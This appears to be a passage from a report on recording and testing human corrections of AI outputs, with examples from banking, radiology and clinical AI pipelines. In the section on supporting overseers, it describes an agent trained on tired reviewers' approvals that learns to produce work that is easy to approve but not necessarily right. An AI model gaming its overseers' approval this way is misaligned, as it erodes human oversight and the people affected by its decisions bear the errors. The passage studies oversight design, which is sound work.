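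The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because an employer can give reviewers information and time but can't simply give them good intentions. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A reviewer at an insurer may likewise have the training, time and authority to overrule a denial but still believe the job is to keep costs down.

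Green's approach has the advantage of reviewing the employer's choices before any employee has to resist them. The EDPS's conditions are more useful once a system is running, and they apply to a bank or an insurer as easily as to a government office. Green wrote about public agencies, which voters can in principle hold to account, but voters have no say in whether O'Dowd's bank may use a document reader.

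## How can corrections be recorded and tested without discouraging them?

An organisation that starts counting its staff's corrections has to decide whether a high count is a bad sign. Engineers from two traditions disagree about this.

Walter Shewhart developed process control in the 1920s while working on the quality of telephone equipment at Bell Laboratories. His follower W. Edwards Deming told manufacturers to stop depending on inspection, because mending faulty goods costs money and doesn't improve the process that produced them. On this view, a clerk who corrects thirty payslips a day is doing rework, and the bank should find out why the document reader fails, fix it and expect corrections to fall.

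Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found resilience engineering in the 2000s. Hollnagel argues that procedures never quite fit the conditions in which people work, so people adjust all the time. He says these adjustments are why things usually go right, though they occasionally make things go wrong. Woods studies how people stretch a system to cope with events its designers didn't prepare for. On this view, a fall in corrections might mean that staff have stopped adapting.

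Both views are right about some corrections. A useful test is whether the same correction would be right next time without anyone looking at the case. Ignoring apostrophes in a surname search nearly always would be, so that correction belongs in the software, as does the death-certificate code that Helsinki's doctors used to type by hand. But Ruth O'Dowd's analyst overrode her score because of a letter about a change of ownership. That correction depended on the letter, and a rule that ignored short employment would also help people who really did start their jobs three months ago. Misread payslips fall in between, because better software would misread fewer of them, but somebody would still have to look at the image to correct the rest.

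When a bank fixes the causes of errors, its staff see fewer errors and get less practice at spotting them. A count of corrections doesn't distinguish between kinds of correction, so the bank needs a more detailed record.

### Keeping both versions and asking for a reason

The easiest way to record a correction is to save the output before and after it. Software can do this automatically, which is how researchers could compare draft and final notes at Irvine. The two versions show what changed but not why. The main problems with keeping both are storage and privacy, because a discarded draft may contain false statements about a patient.

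*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, would also record the reviewer's name, the time, the rationale and a flag showing whether the reviewer improved a decision's wording or replaced the decision. If an agent drafts a letter refusing a loan, a caseworker might soften the tone or approve the loan instead, and without the flag the two records would have the same structure. Counting the flags would help show whether an agent has poor judgement or decides well but writes badly.

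A reviewer can pick a reason code from a menu in a few seconds. The code records what the reviewer believes went wrong, and only if the menu has an option for it. If there is no code for "creased scan", a clerk will choose "other", and a developer will learn nothing about the creases. One way to avoid this is to collect free-text notes for a month and build the menu from them.

It also helps to record when someone found each error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether staff found each defect during review, after review but before release, or after release. It rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often produce an output together. A bank could record the steps at which each error arose and was caught. If most of the document reader's mistakes were caught at final approval, the intake check would need attention.

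Recording and testing corrections doesn't remove the cause of an error unless someone acts on the findings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates documenting a finding from intervening in the system, for example by retraining a model or redesigning an alert. When staff choose the same reason code more than fifty times in a month, a bank might send it to a named developer, who has to reply to those staff.

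### Four things a reviewer can do

A log of changes omits the errors that a reviewer accepted. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes sorting reviews of financial documents into four outcomes. The paper is theoretical and contains no data, so the numbers below are invented. They describe an intake clerk who reviews 1,000 salaries, of which the software misread 40.

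| Outcome | Example | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error corrected | £240 becomes £2,140 | 34 |
| Error accepted | £21,400 stays on the file | 4 |
| Correct output changed | The clerk takes a genuine bonus for a misreading | 6 |
| Case escalated | A stain hides a digit, so a colleague phones the employer | 6 |
| Correct output left alone (not one of Lonkar's four) | | 950 |

The colleague finds that the software misread two of the six escalated salaries. The clerk therefore stopped 36 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 90%, but made six of the 960 correct salaries wrong. The file now has ten wrong salaries instead of 40.

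The clerk changed 40 salaries and the software misread 40, so a manager who compared the two totals might conclude the clerk had caught everything. To fill in the table properly, somebody has to recheck salaries the clerk left alone, which is slow because so few are wrong. An auditor who rechecked 100 of those 954 salaries would have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding no errors.

Finding no errors in a sample would prove little. Lonkar gives the standard formula for the highest error rate compatible with an error-free sample, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n independent cases. With 100 error-free cases, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean 28 accepted errors instead of four. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 2,995 error-free cases.

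### Planting errors

An auditor who plants errors already knows where they are. The best example from real work is a breast screening study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a test.

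The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the test session, where half the cases had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways too, but if anything the radiologists should have been more careful in ordinary work, when they thought patients were waiting for results. In this case, the higher stakes did not keep them from missing more cancers when cancer was rare.

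The planted cases needed safeguards. The researchers invented names, dates of birth and identity numbers, attached suitable histories, and kept the cases out of official results. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case then learned that it was a plant. The researchers also planted few enough cases that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. A bank would likewise need invented applicants whose loans could never be entered in the ledger or reported to a credit bureau.

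Planted errors can change the behaviour they are used to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter T among similar shapes. When the researchers added trials with a known target, the students also found more of the real targets. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. When students had to look for both a T and an O, extra practice with one letter helped them much less in finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the students looked more readily at shapes like the planted targets, while the number of shapes they inspected did not change.

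If the same is true of payslips, planting misread digits would make the intake clerk better at catching misread digits, but perhaps no better at noticing another person's payslip in the file. The measured catch rate would also be higher than before the planting began. That is good for applicants, but a bank that stopped planting errors shouldn't expect the higher rate to last.

Planted cases may increase false alarms. These stayed rare in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets almost tripled them, to about 20%, in one experiment simulating breast screening. Participants found more targets mainly because they had become more willing to say that one was there. A test should therefore include sound cases as well as faulty ones, as the Boston study did.

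*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a simple measure for a whole pipeline. A company whose AI agents do research work plants flaws across all the agents' activity and measures the share that neither the automated monitors nor the staff find. A bank could do the same by planting misread payslips at the first step. The result would reflect every later check, including those nobody had thought to list.

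Asking reviewers how well they do is no substitute for testing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

### Leaving out a check on purpose

Planted errors measure what a check catches, but staff at later steps might have caught the same errors. In the five-step example, dropping the first check added only three wrong applications. To find out whether the pipeline needs a check, an organisation can skip it for a random sample of cases and compare the results with the rest. The credit-slider experiment had a similar design, since its control group could not correct the model's figure.

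Skipping a check lets some errors through, so it should be limited to cases where they do little harm and someone can undo it. Lonkar's rule for deciding when to review a case helps to identify them. Let q be the probability that the output is right, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability that the output is still wrong after the review. Accepting the output costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

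q < 1 − r − c/L.

For the clerk in the table, q is 0.96 and r is 0.01. Suppose a review costs 50p. If a wrong salary costs £200, accepting without review costs £8 on average and reviewing costs £2.50, so the clerk should review it. If an error in another field costs only £10, accepting costs 40p and reviewing costs 60p, so the clerk should accept it. L must include the applicant's losses as well as the bank's, or the bank will experiment at applicants' expense.

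Suppose the bank skips the check for 500 such cases, keeps it for another 500, and then has someone closely examine all 1,000. If 20 are wrong in the first group and five in the second, the check lowers the error rate by three percentage points, give or take about two. The experiment lets through about 15 extra errors, which cost £150 at £10 each, and staff can correct them as soon as the comparison is over. The close examination would probably cost more than the errors.

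The software's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

### Does a corrected error stay corrected?

All these methods evaluate a correction by whether it removes the error. In a pipeline where an AI system makes a series of decisions, the correction also becomes an input to the next decision. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a correction is used this way.

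In one study, AI systems worked through 300 patients' cases in stages, drawn from a Chinese hospital, an American hospital and a set of teaching examples. At each stage, the system was given only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. Clinicians then rated a sample of the decisions. In the Chinese cases, 55% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, most often by leaving out something urgent. Checking only the final diagnosis would have missed all of these decisions.

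For the test of corrections, they took 150 runs at the point where the system appeared to have made its first error. From there they repeated the next two decisions four times, with different feedback each time:

- no correction
- a bare rejection, which told the system to reconsider
- a structured correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the reason
- the same content in ordinary prose.

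| Feedback | Original error gone at the next decision | New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The prose version resolved 72.6% of the errors, so the content mattered far more than the format. A bare rejection was almost useless. A reviewer who can only "approve" or "reject" may have the formal power to stop an AI system but very little power to correct it. Here the reason is more than a record, because the system needs it to correct the case in hand.

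Repairing the error often didn't make the next steps safe. After a structured correction, the system resolved the error, made a defensible next decision and introduced no new unsafe problem in only 39.6% of runs. In 21.4%, it resolved the error and then ran into a new one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept using a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. The old overlay on the restaurant loans went out of date in a similar way, counting the same risk twice once the model had improved.

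The difference in new problems between a structured correction and a bare rejection is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 19 percentage points. An AI model drafted the corrections. Clinicians rated 72% of them valid and thought that 9% introduced a new risk. They confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 runs, although the pattern was much the same in those runs. Ten clinicians in a pilot rated the same 50 errors and barely agreed on which were potentially harmful. Only AI systems received the corrections, so the audit doesn't show how often a human colleague would keep relying on an outdated correction.

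It is worth recording the evidence behind a correction and reviewing the two or three decisions that follow it, because a log entry marked "resolved" would hide any new problem.

### Supporting the people who oversee agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill the job requires. They want developers and employers to treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agents' abilities, and they sort their proposals into six groups.

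| Group | Example from the paper | What it might mean at O'Dowd's bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | People record their own view before they see the system's | The analyst notes a decision before the score appears |
| Decision design | People review a finished unit of work instead of every small action | The caseworker checks one complete file, not ten pop-ups |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants errors, or watches for faster reviews with the same approval rate | The bank adds invented payslips |
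| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI | The clerk reads some payslips unaided |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Nobody approves files all day |
| Role design | Reviewers don't gain from approving, and have no volume targets | The lending manager's bonus doesn't depend on loans approved |

They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat an approval as a sign of good work and train the agent on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever is smooth and easy to skim, the agent learns to produce more of that. A bank that retrained its software on uncorrected files would run the same risk, because some of those files contain errors the clerk accepted.

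Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on reviewers noticing that their attention has slipped, which is a strong argument for including them. But the paper borrows most of its mechanisms from other research and doesn't test how well they work together. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that work on oversight consists mostly of conceptual argument or controlled studies with artificial tasks, so there is little evidence from real workplaces. Some of the proposals could also conflict. Friction slows people down, and a reviewer with a full queue may look for a way to avoid it.

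### Why staff might refuse to take part

The most obvious objection to recording corrections is the time it takes, as the Ontario nurse who feared drowning in paperwork pointed out. Software can save the original and corrected versions automatically, so staff need to give only the reason, and only for some corrections. If the intake clerk makes 600 corrections a month and writes a short note on a random one in twenty, that is 30 notes. If ten of them mention creases, the true share of corrections involving creases is probably between a sixth and a half. Though imprecise, this estimate is enough for a developer to decide where to start.

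Staff may also fear that their employer will use the record against them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Many airports already test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that these tests are also used to identify screeners who detect too few threats. Becker and colleagues add that American screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

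That may be reasonable for people who look for bombs and see many test images. With fewer tests, individual scores mean little. The Boston radiologists each saw about eight planted cases, roughly four of them with cancer. A radiologist with the average miss rate of 30% would miss at least two of four cancers about a third of the time by chance. Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as one observer, and a bank could report its results by step instead of by person.

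The bank can't delete the names, because it may need to find out who inflated a friend's salary. It can keep them in a restricted log that managers may open to investigate suspected fraud but not to appraise staff. American aviation goes further. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send safety reports to NASA, which removes their identities before sharing the information, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly. Neither method works well when one clerk handles a step alone, because the figures for that step then describe only that clerk's work.

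Override rates are easy to game once they become targets. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people are under pressure to meet it. Local managers in Poland discouraged employment advisers from changing the software's categories, which would have kept the override rate low however many mistakes the software made. If a bank demanded more overrides, staff could meet the target with trivial or harmful changes. The rate also doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones. The clerk in the table made 34 good corrections and six bad ones, but a clerk with the same rate could have made ten good ones and 30 bad ones.

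*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining escalations, near-miss reports, the quality of overrides, and whether reviewers could actually change the outcome. Planted cases that include correct outputs can measure override quality, because a reviewer who changes everything will spoil the correct ones. But people can game planted cases too if they learn to recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some of the airport images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective.

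The hardest problem is that keeping a record can lead people to hide their workarounds. The nurses who scanned copies of a patient's barcode left a log that looked perfect. Similarly, some Claude Code users responded to frequent approval requests by switching them off. If O'Dowd's bank reprimanded the second clerk for not following the search procedure, the clerk might keep retyping surnames without mentioning it, or might follow the procedure and report that O'Dowd had no credit history.

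More logging won't solve this, because staff are avoiding the log. The barcode researchers learned about the copies by following nurses around and talking to them. A bank could have someone outside the line of management sit with each team for a day or two every few months and ask what they do when the software gets it wrong. The bank would then have to fix the cause or approve the workaround, and tell the staff which. The Helsinki doctors stopped writing tickets when they heard how long the backlog was, and a bank could expect its staff to stop describing their workarounds if it did nothing about them.
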